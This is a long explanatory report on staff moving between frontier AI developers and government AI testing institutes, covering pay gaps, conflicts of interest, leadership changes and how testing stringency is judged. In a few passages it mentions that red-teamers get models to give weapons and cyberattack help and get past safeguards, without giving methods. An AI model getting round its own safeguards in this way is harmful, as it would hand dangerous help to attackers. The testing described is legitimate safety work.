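# The revolving door between frontier AI labs and government AI testing institutes

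## The testing institutes and how people move between them and AI companies

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the companies it oversees, tests or buys from. Researchers have studied it for decades among financial regulators and defense officials. Since 2023 it has also appeared at government institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence models, often before the public can use them. These institutes hire from the companies whose models they test, and some of their staff later leave for the same companies. These companies, called frontier developers or frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

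A long-standing worry is that an official who used to work for a company, or hopes to, may go easy on it. But the same person may know exactly where the company cuts corners, and because the technology is so new, there may be hardly anyone else to hire. The oldest of the AI testing institutes dates only from November 2023, so any judgment about how these effects balance out there is still largely inference.

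The UK government founded the oldest institute as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), giving more weight to security risks, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by the trade association techUK. The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

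### What the institutes do

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release. The developer agrees to give the institute access to the model, and the amount of access varies. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which are the filters and training meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. These details matter because a tester who knows how a filter works can target weak points that an outsider would have to guess.

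The institute's staff then try to get the model to do dangerous things. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI has induced AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and execute cyberattacks. Such tests can measure both what a model can do without safeguards and how much effort it takes to get past them.

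The testers then tell the developer what they found so it can fix weaknesses. Both AISI and CAISI do this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Testers can also share findings within government. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and in late 2026 it briefed the prime minister by letter on the growing risks from AI.

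The last step, which doesn't always happen, is publication. AISI publishes research, while CAISI has stopped releasing reports on particular systems. Both institutes also do work that isn't tied to individual releases. AISI studies ways to reduce risks and maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations that several other national institutes and independent testers use. According to Axios' *Scoop*, CAISI's job includes developing testing methods and supporting standards for advanced AI.

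CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million for AISI. AISI has also had to hire quickly. Its technical team grew from just over 30, according to an older recruitment page, to 100, according to a 2025 job advertisement. A 2026 advertisement for a director gave the institute's total size as approximately 200 staff, including policy and national security staff as well as researchers and engineers.

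AISI is close to the center of government. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency whose director is also CAISI's acting head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

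### Access by consent

Developers do not need approval from AISI or CAISI to launch a model, and AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI is not a regulator. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

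AISI's access to new models can easily lapse. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays reporting by Politico. A British official confirmed the policy to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company described as available only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic probably held the model back because of the request.

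Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On October 12 the government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nobody presented the access as a permanent right. When asked how long the arrangement would last, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

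At the start of December 2026 the British government was still asking AI companies to cooperate, and its proposals gave AISI no power to compel them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to seek international safeguards before the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027, as The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports.

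The American arrangement also rests on consent. Under Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. In September 2026 companies signed a further voluntary accord with President Trump, promising to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The wider US government has other ways to restrict a model, and earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, but this does not make CAISI a licensing body.

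The European Union has gone further with its AI Act of 2024, which gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement against these developers. An official who moves from the AI Office to a frontier developer therefore leaves a body that can punish the new employer, which is closer to the classic revolving door than a move from AISI or CAISI.

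Most other countries with an institute have followed the British example, at least in outline. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in 10 other countries, including Japan and France, and write that Britain often helped to set them up.

### Four forms of movement

People and influence pass between these institutes and the developers in four ways.

The simplest kind of move is recruitment from labs, in which someone leaves a developer to work at an institute. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a selling point of such hires. Its recruitment page advertised "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its technical staff and offered applicants "priority access to top models". A recruit may bring knowledge of how the company trains and checks its models, friendships with the old team, shares in the company, or quite possibly all three.

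Testers also leave the institutes for AI companies. Unlike recruitment from the companies, these moves can matter before they happen, because a tester who hopes for a job at a developer next year may already behave differently today, and no employment record will show it. A departing tester also takes along knowledge of how the government tests, which is useful both to a company that wants safer models and to one that only wants to pass the tests.

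A secondment is a temporary posting to another organization, usually with a right of return. Someone in a dual post holds positions at two organizations at once. In either arrangement, the person may have obligations to both employers at the same time. Unlike an ordinary official, a researcher on secondment from a developer knows who their next employer will be.

Shared professional networks can link testers and developers' staff without anyone changing jobs. They may have studied together or worked in the same research groups before joining their present employers. The field is small and closely connected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of organizations that grew up around AISI and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and the testing firm Apollo Research. These networks are relevant here because they can carry the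 same loyalties and information as a job change, and because job changes help create them.

A new job is easier to document than a friendship or an ambition, because it usually has a date and often a public announcement. But even a well-documented move establishes only that a person changed employers. Showing that a test became softer or harder as a result requires evidence from the testing itself.

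### What stringency means for a body that cannot forbid a release

Stringency is how demanding an overseer is. For a conventional regulator, one can begin to measure it by counting the actions the regulator takes against companies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of AI-enabled medical devices, require changes to their labels and withdraw permission to sell them. If the agency's officials were growing lenient towards a manufacturer, they might take fewer of these actions.

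AISI and CAISI have no comparable actions to count. Rost borrows from the political scientist Mark Bovens a test of accountability with three conditions: an overseer can observe conduct, can require an explanation for it, and can impose consequences. A voluntary testing institute meets the condition of observation only as far as the developer allows. It can ask for explanations but not insist on them, and it has no formal penalties. What remains is how hard the institute tests, what it reports, and how firmly it presses for fixes. Those come down to a series of choices that its staff make with a good deal of discretion:

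- What to test. No institute can examine every danger in every model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it tests "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which already implies a selection. Choosing cyberattacks over biological weapons, or one company's model over another's, changes what the institute can find.
- How long and how hard to test. Suppose that an attempt to get past a safeguard fails 50 times. The testers can stop and record that the safeguard held, or they can spend another week on it and perhaps break it on the 500th attempt. The developer's launch date may settle the matter, unless the institute asks for more time.
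- How to word a finding. "The model gave useful help with an attack" and "the model gave partial help in some trials" could both be fair descriptions of the same results. A company, or a minister, would react to them quite differently.
- How firmly to press for a fix. The institute can mention a weakness in a technical note, or it can raise it with the company's leadership and say that the release ought to wait.
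- Whether to publish, and when. A public report before launch puts pressure on a developer. The same report six months later is mostly of historical interest, and a private one leaves the decision with the company.

Outsiders cannot tell from the results alone how strict the testers were. If a report lists few problems, the model may be safe or the testers may have stopped early, and readers can hardly tell which unless the report gives the time spent and the methods tried. A long list of problems may likewise reflect a dangerous model rather than strict testers.

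Voluntary access also makes the revolving door's effects harder to identify. De Zoete has credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with making its tests possible. An institute that depends on such relationships has a reason to be tactful with developers even if none of its staff has ever worked for one or wants to. If someone showed that AISI words its findings gently, fear of losing access would be, on its face, at least as plausible an explanation as the revolving door. Separating the two would require comparing testers with and without ties to a company inside the same institute, where everyone depends equally on access.

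These choices could matter more if the Commons committee gets the new regulator it wants. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be separate from AISI and have powers to delay or prohibit a model's deployment and to suspend services whose risks nobody can control. AISI would supply technical evidence for ministers' decisions about which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. AISI's staff still could not block a release themselves, but their wording of a finding might determine whether the regulator did.

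## Why the institutes recruit from the companies they test

The case for hiring from frontier developers is that few people elsewhere have done comparable work. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that every kind of AI safety work was short of people, that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, and that it was especially bad among senior researchers. He was also recruiting, since the essay ends by inviting readers to apply, but the skills AISI advertises for and the salaries labs pay for them suggest that he was right.

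### What people learn inside a lab

Much of a tester's work is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that handles a task badly at first may do it well with a different prompt, software tools, more tries, or further training that stops it from refusing. The tester has to know which of these to try, and when a poor result comes from a flaw in the test. People at labs practice this constantly because their employers want the best performance from every model, and they practice on models that nobody outside the lab has seen.

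Testing agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, also takes engineering. To test whether an agent can find a weakness in a computer network, for example, testers have to run it many times in sealed-off copies of a network and read enough of the records to distinguish a model that couldn't do the task from one that failed because of a faulty server. *Research Scientist*, a 2025 AISI job advertisement, listed research on measuring and improving agents, as well as work on fine-tuning models (adjusting them with further training) and on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Few organizations besides the labs can afford to pretrain a large model, so few people elsewhere have done it.

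Someone who has helped train a model is also more likely to know how its safeguards work. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter that checks its output, and a trick that gets past one may not work on the other.

AISI's cyber tests show how a team without this experience could understate a risk. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. To keep results comparable, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has acknowledged that this cap lowers the models' success rate, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the estimate.

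Suppose a model needs four million tokens to break into a test network, but the test caps it at 2.5 million. It fails and gets the same score as a model that could never break in. A tester who has watched agents run for longer would suspect that the cap caused the failure, but one who hasn't might report the score as the limit of the model's ability. Officials would then prepare only for attackers who use no more than 2.5 million tokens.

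This example is better evidence for needing skilled testers than for needing people from labs. AISI studied the effect itself and in March 2026 published evidence, which anyone can read, that larger budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites that work to show how much computing power a regulator needs. AISI also has skilled testers who didn't come from labs. The 25-year-old leader of one of its red teams, which simulate attacks on AI systems, chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

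So outsiders can learn these skills, at least in part. Lab staff probably have a head start, because they see the problems of each new generation of models before anyone else. If so, the advantage fades after they leave, and an institute that wants it has to keep hiring people who left a lab recently.

### The pay gap

Gardhouse and colleagues compare what senior technical staff could earn in early 2026, converted into US dollars. They include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous autonomous abilities.

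| Employer | Annual pay for technical roles, before equity |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures are the least certain because they come from salary reports on the websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, filtered for European offices (mainly in London, Dublin and Munich). They also leave out company shares, which can be worth a great deal to an employee of a fast-growing lab.

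AISI's top salary is now higher than the comparison implies. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical roles that was open in 2026, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary is roughly $195,000 at the October 2026 rate of about $1.34 to the pound. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but the base at the top level is only £74,605, and the rest is a "technical allowance" that earns no pension contribution. Even with the resulting contribution of about £21,600, the package is below the bottom of the companies' range.

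These totals are the same as in 2024, when AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised £85,000 to £135,000 for the three middle levels of the scale. Between the 2024 and 2026 advertisements, the base salary for the lowest of those levels rose by £4,860 and the minimum allowance fell by the same amount. After inflation, AISI's offer fell in value over those two years, while the companies were growing very fast.

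The pay gap is proportionally even wider for policy staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put their pay at AISI at the equivalent of $49,000 to $74,000, while the labs' European offices pay $199,000 to $290,000 for policy and legal roles. Policy analysts can also come from outside the labs, so scarcity does little to explain hiring them from labs. The pay gap could still lead them to leave the institute.

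People accept the lower salary because AISI offers early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish and no pressure to ship a product. Irving gave another reason, which was that safety work inside a lab also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits often outweighed that risk, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Recruits who share his view are probably not typical of staff at the companies they leave.

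### Staff numbers and vacancies

AISI is large for this field, with roughly 200 staff, about half of them technical. The EU AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, just short of its goal of 140, but they were spread over six units that also covered subjects such as robotics. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, METR has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks from agents.

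Money is only one of the AI Office's hiring problems. Gardhouse and colleagues report that slow recruitment under the European Commission's employment rules and pressure to balance staff from different member states left some posts empty, including leadership roles.

CAISI has a much tighter budget. If it spent its entire $10 million on salaries at the bottom of METR's range, it could employ 50 people and would have nothing left for computers or buildings. Its leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned a few months later.

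The AI Security Institute's vacancies are harder to interpret. In October 2026 its *Current openings* listed eight jobs, four of which were general invitations to express interest, including one for research director. The institute has used a single advertisement to hire at several levels of seniority, so the number of listings is a poor guide to how many people it wants, even if eight looks low for an institute of 200. The listings also don't show how many suitable candidates apply.

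### Other places to find testers

Academics bring research skills, and AISI can afford them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, an October 2026 job advertisement from Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offered £96,000 to £115,000, less than AISI's upper pay levels. AISI has already hired a professor, Yarin Gal, its former research director. But most academics have had little chance to work on the largest models, so AISI would have to give them time to learn.

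A university post doesn't guarantee distance from the labs either. Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of an article in Nature, describes the many start-ups and research organizations that grew up around DeepMind in London, alongside the universities. An academic from that community may have no financial tie to a lab but may have taught many of its safety researchers.

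**National laboratories and intelligence agencies** are the recruiting sources with the fewest ties to AI labs. They supply people who can judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, or whether a cyberattack resembles what hostile states attempt. AISI employs some people from the intelligence agencies. Its government partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

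Few of these specialists are likely to have trained a frontier model, though, and they can't assess a dangerous answer if the testers never get the model to produce it. Security vetting also narrows the pool. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the ordinary levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten or more. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for its own technical jobs. Relying heavily on the agencies would rule out many of those candidates and tie the testers more closely to the security services' priorities.

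**Contractors** can supply a complete team quickly. But METR's technical salaries start above AISI's top level, so a government that hired a firm like METR would probably pay more for each tester and build up less knowledge of its own. It would also still rely on former lab employees. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such employees would work for the contractor rather than the government, which may make their ties to the labs harder for officials to see and manage.

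Training novices is the only one of these options that increases the number of testers in the world. AISI already does some of this. Its pay scale starts at £65,000, and its 2026 advertisement *Research Scientist* lists mentoring junior researchers among the duties. The red team's leader is young, which suggests that talented people can become useful quickly, although one case doesn't show how many could do the same.

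Novices have not worked at a lab, but training them takes time from senior researchers, who Irving thought were in shortest supply. Someone who joins on £65,000 and is trained to break safeguards well can expect a lab to offer several times that. If the institute hires novices instead of former lab employees, it may therefore end up with staff who hope to work for a lab later.

AISI has considerable **special pay and hiring authority**, which lets it depart from the normal rules of government employment. The technical allowance nearly doubles the base salary at the top of the scale, and according to the advertisement, the job is outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital and technology staff. AISI can sponsor visas for technical recruits, whereas its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. It has also advertised its posts as loans and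 secondments of 12 to 24 months, which let people try government work without giving up their old jobs.

These powers probably explain much of AISI's advantage over the EU AI Office. They don't reduce ties to labs and may increase them, because the people an institute most needs special pay to attract already work at labs.

### Whether scarcity is a budget choice

A critic could reply that the experts are scarce only at the salaries governments choose to offer. The British government does offer more for some posts. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence advertised for a chief AI officer at up to £185,000, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. That is £40,000 more than AISI's top technical salary.

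Matching the labs' salaries would not be expensive by government standards. Raising AISI's top salary to $422,000, the upper end of the labs' usual range, would cost about £170,000 a year. Giving 100 technical staff a raise of that size would cost £17 million a year before employer taxes, roughly a quarter of the £66 million or so that Mint's *AI oversight* gives as AISI's annual budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million. That would pay for the raises for about seven years. The budget problem is worse in the United States, where CAISI's whole budget would barely cover a small team at market rates. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

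If experienced testers work mainly at labs, an institute with a bigger budget would mostly hire more people from those labs. Doubling salaries would attract more lab employees, but the companies can respond by raising their own offers or adding shares. The institute may also be unable to use some of a recruit's expertise, because the recruit may have to stand aside from tests of a former employer. Higher pay could bring in better candidates this year without making them any less connected to the industry.

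That reply is convincing for the next year or two, when an institute can hire only people who already have the skills, but less so over a longer period. Higher pay would help the institute keep the academics and novices it trains, and would make lab jobs less tempting to everyone else. Someone who joined AISI straight from university at its launch in November 2023 would by now have three years' experience of testing frontier models, which is a long time in this field. How much AISI still relies on lab alumni in 2030 will depend partly on how many such people it has hired and whether it pays them enough to stay.

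## People who move from AI companies to the institutes

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published the share of its technical staff who have worked at a frontier developer. AISI's recruitment page mentioned "senior alumni" of the labs without giving a number. AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing* relays a newer description, which doesn't give one either. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the center's staff by skill, such as software engineering, biological security and measurement science, rather than by previous employer.

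Even a published share of staff who had worked at a lab would depend on whom the institute counted. A researcher who left DeepMind last month and someone who interned there in 2019 have both worked at a lab, but the researcher probably has much closer ties to it. The Star's description of AISI's staff as coming from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies is even vaguer, since most tech companies don't build frontier models.

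The documented moves are a small and unusual sample, mostly involving senior people, because their appointments attract announcements and press coverage. Senior staff probably run few tests themselves, but they have more say than most of their colleagues over what the institute tests and how it words its findings.

### Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung

Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He had worked on AI for ten years before taking the AISI job, his first in government.

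Irving's main reason for moving was that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. He wrote that every existing technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and that researchers had known about many of the unsolved problems for years. He thought that most employees and leaders at the labs meant well, but that market pressure constantly pushed them to put speed before caution, and that governments could help the companies coordinate on safer choices. He asked many people for advice about the move, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He called the change "a personal relief".

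The essay was written to recruit, but it still shows that someone can arrive from two labs with a low opinion of their incentives and a fairly high opinion of their staff. A chief scientist's work also may not centre on testing his former employers' models. When he wrote the essay, Irving worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, though he also advised on evaluations.

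Jade Leung worked on AI governance at OpenAI before she joined the British government. She helped set up AISI, became its chief technology officer, and also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, first under Keir Starmer and then under Andy Burnham. She therefore helped direct the testing of her former employer's models while advising the prime minister on AI policy.

That policy included attracting investment. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centers. An adviser who wants AI companies to invest in Britain has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if she has spent her whole career in the civil service. If AISI had gone easy on a company during those years, it would be hard to tell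 whether her old job or her second government job influenced it more.

Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of what the government called personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The announcement praised her experience "at the forefront of AI safety and security" but didn't mention OpenAI.

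### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic shares

Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, came from technology investing and was an early backer of Anthropic. The government has published more about his financial interests than about those of any other recruit described here because, as a board appointee, he must declare them under the code for board members of public bodies. The code doesn't apply to ordinary staff, so it doesn't require the people who run the tests to declare their shares.

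Hogarth took charge of AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in June 2023. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, his agreement with the department's most senior civil servant took effect on June 14. It barred him from holding investments directly related to the institute's work. He had four such investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, which the department had judged to be out of scope.

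The register doesn't give a date for the Anthropic sale, but the sale was complete when the department updated the page in February 2025. The date matters less than it normally would because the agreement fixed the price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth was appointed. If he had instead sold at the market price in late 2024, he could have raised his own payout by praising Anthropic as chair or keeping an awkward finding quiet. With the price fixed, nothing that happened after his appointment could increase his payout, even while the sale was pending.

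The arrangement probably cost Hogarth a lot of money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A holding worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second, before dilution from new shares. The register doesn't give the size of his stake, so nobody can work out his actual loss from it. He told the newspaper that selling was "expensive" but right, and that with a mortgage to pay it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

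Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. The agreement exempts passive minority holdings through collective funds. He also had to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and to keep non-public information from his role away from his outside interests. These last two duties depend on conduct that outsiders can't observe, whereas officials can check the records of a sale.

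The February 2025 register gives his term as chair only up to December 9, 2025, yet he was still chair in May 2026.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was an early recruit to CAISI and became its head of AI safety in 2024. In 2026, someone seems to have lost a post there because of a past job at a lab.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out within days, and the Washington Post and the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave different accounts of how it happened. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) gives the Post's account, and Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives the Daily Signal's.

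| | Washington Post | Daily Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started work? | Yes, on Monday, April 20 | He was going through onboarding |
| Who made the decision? | The White House, which pushed him out on Thursday, April 23 | The Commerce Department, which picked Chris Fall instead |
| Why? | Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic | The department decided to go in a different direction |
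| Who told the reporters? | People who spoke anonymously | Anonymous sources and a Commerce official |

The accounts differ less on timing than they seem to, because new employees usually spend their first days on paperwork and introductions. Burns could have started on Monday and still have been in onboarding on Thursday. Mitchell's article also ends with a note that an earlier version had said Burns would "leave" CAISI, which implied that he had already joined. The corrected text drops that implication.

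The larger disagreement is over who made the decision and why. Commerce thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and praised Fall's scientific leadership, but it didn't explain why it had changed its mind about Burns so soon after selecting him. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Post reported that the White House acted after it realized Burns had worked for Anthropic. If so, someone in the government had approved him without making sure the White House knew about his most recent job.

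Many later reports agree with the Post, but some just repeat it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that Burns had been "ousted just four days into his tenure". His letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published, cites the Post for this. It also says that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, and asks the department to provide a justification for the removal by September 1. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also calls it a firing, without attribution.

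The Post's version is probably closer to what happened, because it explains the haste and Commerce's doesn't. The motive still rests on anonymous sources.

### Conflict of interest and the dispute with Anthropic

An ordinary objection to appointing Burns was that he might go easy on Anthropic because he owned its shares or had friends there. Much the same concern applied to OpenAI, his earlier employer. Governments usually handle such conflicts by making the official sell the shares and stand aside from decisions about the company. Standing aside would have been awkward here, since a CAISI director who can't deal with Anthropic or OpenAI can't do a large part of the job. But an official worried about such a conflict would normally raise it before the appointee's first day.

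The reported objection was instead about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had asked for unrestricted use of the company's technology and been refused. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the dispute concerned safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The dispute was still bitter in April, though Anthropic won a court ruling against the Pentagon in August, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

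If the White House removed Burns because of this fight, selling his shares or promising to recuse himself would not have kept him in the job, because he would still have been a former Anthropic employee. The government did not avoid the company consistently, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time.

The two worries can overlap. An administration in a dispute with a company has a sensible reason to keep that company's recent employees away from sensitive decisions about it. The case is poor evidence on whether former lab staff are lenient testers, because Burns had no time to influence a test. It is more likely to affect recruitment. An Anthropic researcher considering CAISI now has to weigh the risk of giving up a much better-paid job and then losing the new one within a week, through no fault of their own. If this deters Anthropic's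 staff but not OpenAI's or Google's, CAISI could end up with former employees of some developers and none from a competitor, making its ties to the industry more lopsided.

### Chris Fall and the vacancy

Fall, by contrast, came to CAISI after nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reports that he has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked for more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and three years at the White House science office, and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Neither article mentions a job at an AI lab.

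In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fall was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring it, Financial Express reports, citing Politico. The government lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. Any director of CAISI will get to know the developers' executives, even without having worked for a developer.

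Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns. The center had been losing influence. Earlier in July, the White House had left it out of Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, although the Commerce Department took part.

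Arvind Raman has been the acting director since then. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he became NIST's director, as NIST (2026) announced that same July. Later that month the Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the post was still empty, and the department does not appear to have filled it by early December.

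Choosing a director from outside the labs spared CAISI an argument about Anthropic but didn't bring stable leadership. One director was gone in days and another in three months, so it would be hard to attribute any change in how CAISI tests models to either man's previous employers.

### What a recruit may bring besides skill

Unsold equity is the easiest of these ties to measure. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Employees who leave lose whatever hasn't vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about the dangers of AI, told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested. He said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon didn't join a government institute, but a tester who had stayed at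 the lab those two extra months would still gain from a higher valuation until they sold their shares. Selling may take time, because shares in a private company have no open market.

Suppose a tester still owns $2 million of a developer's shares and has to report a serious weakness in its new model. If the finding would lower the company's value by 1%, the tester stands to lose $20,000. This is about a tenth of the top annual salary on AISI's technical pay scale and nearly a quarter of the lowest.

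The temptation is smaller than that, though, because the tester only partly controls the outcome. If softer wording would reduce the chance of the 1% fall by five percentage points, it is worth $1,000 to the tester on average, which is hardly a reason to risk a career. Few findings would change a large developer's value by even 1%, which is $9 billion for a company worth $900 billion. The dangerous cases are the rare ones, such as a finding that delays a flagship model for months. If that took 10% off the company's value, the tester would lose $200,000, slightly more than a year's pay at the top of AISI's scale.

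Owning shares in an AI company can also make a tester harsher on its competitors. A tester who owns Anthropic stock might gain if OpenAI has to postpone a release. Recusal from tests of Anthropic's models would not remove that interest, but selling the shares would.

But selling can cost the recruit far more than slanting a report could earn. If the company doubles in value during a two-year posting, a tester who sold $2 million in shares at the start has given up $2 million, a hundred times the loss from the 1% finding. So a recruit may resist selling for reasons unrelated to wanting to slant a report, and an institute that requires a sale will probably lose some good applicants.

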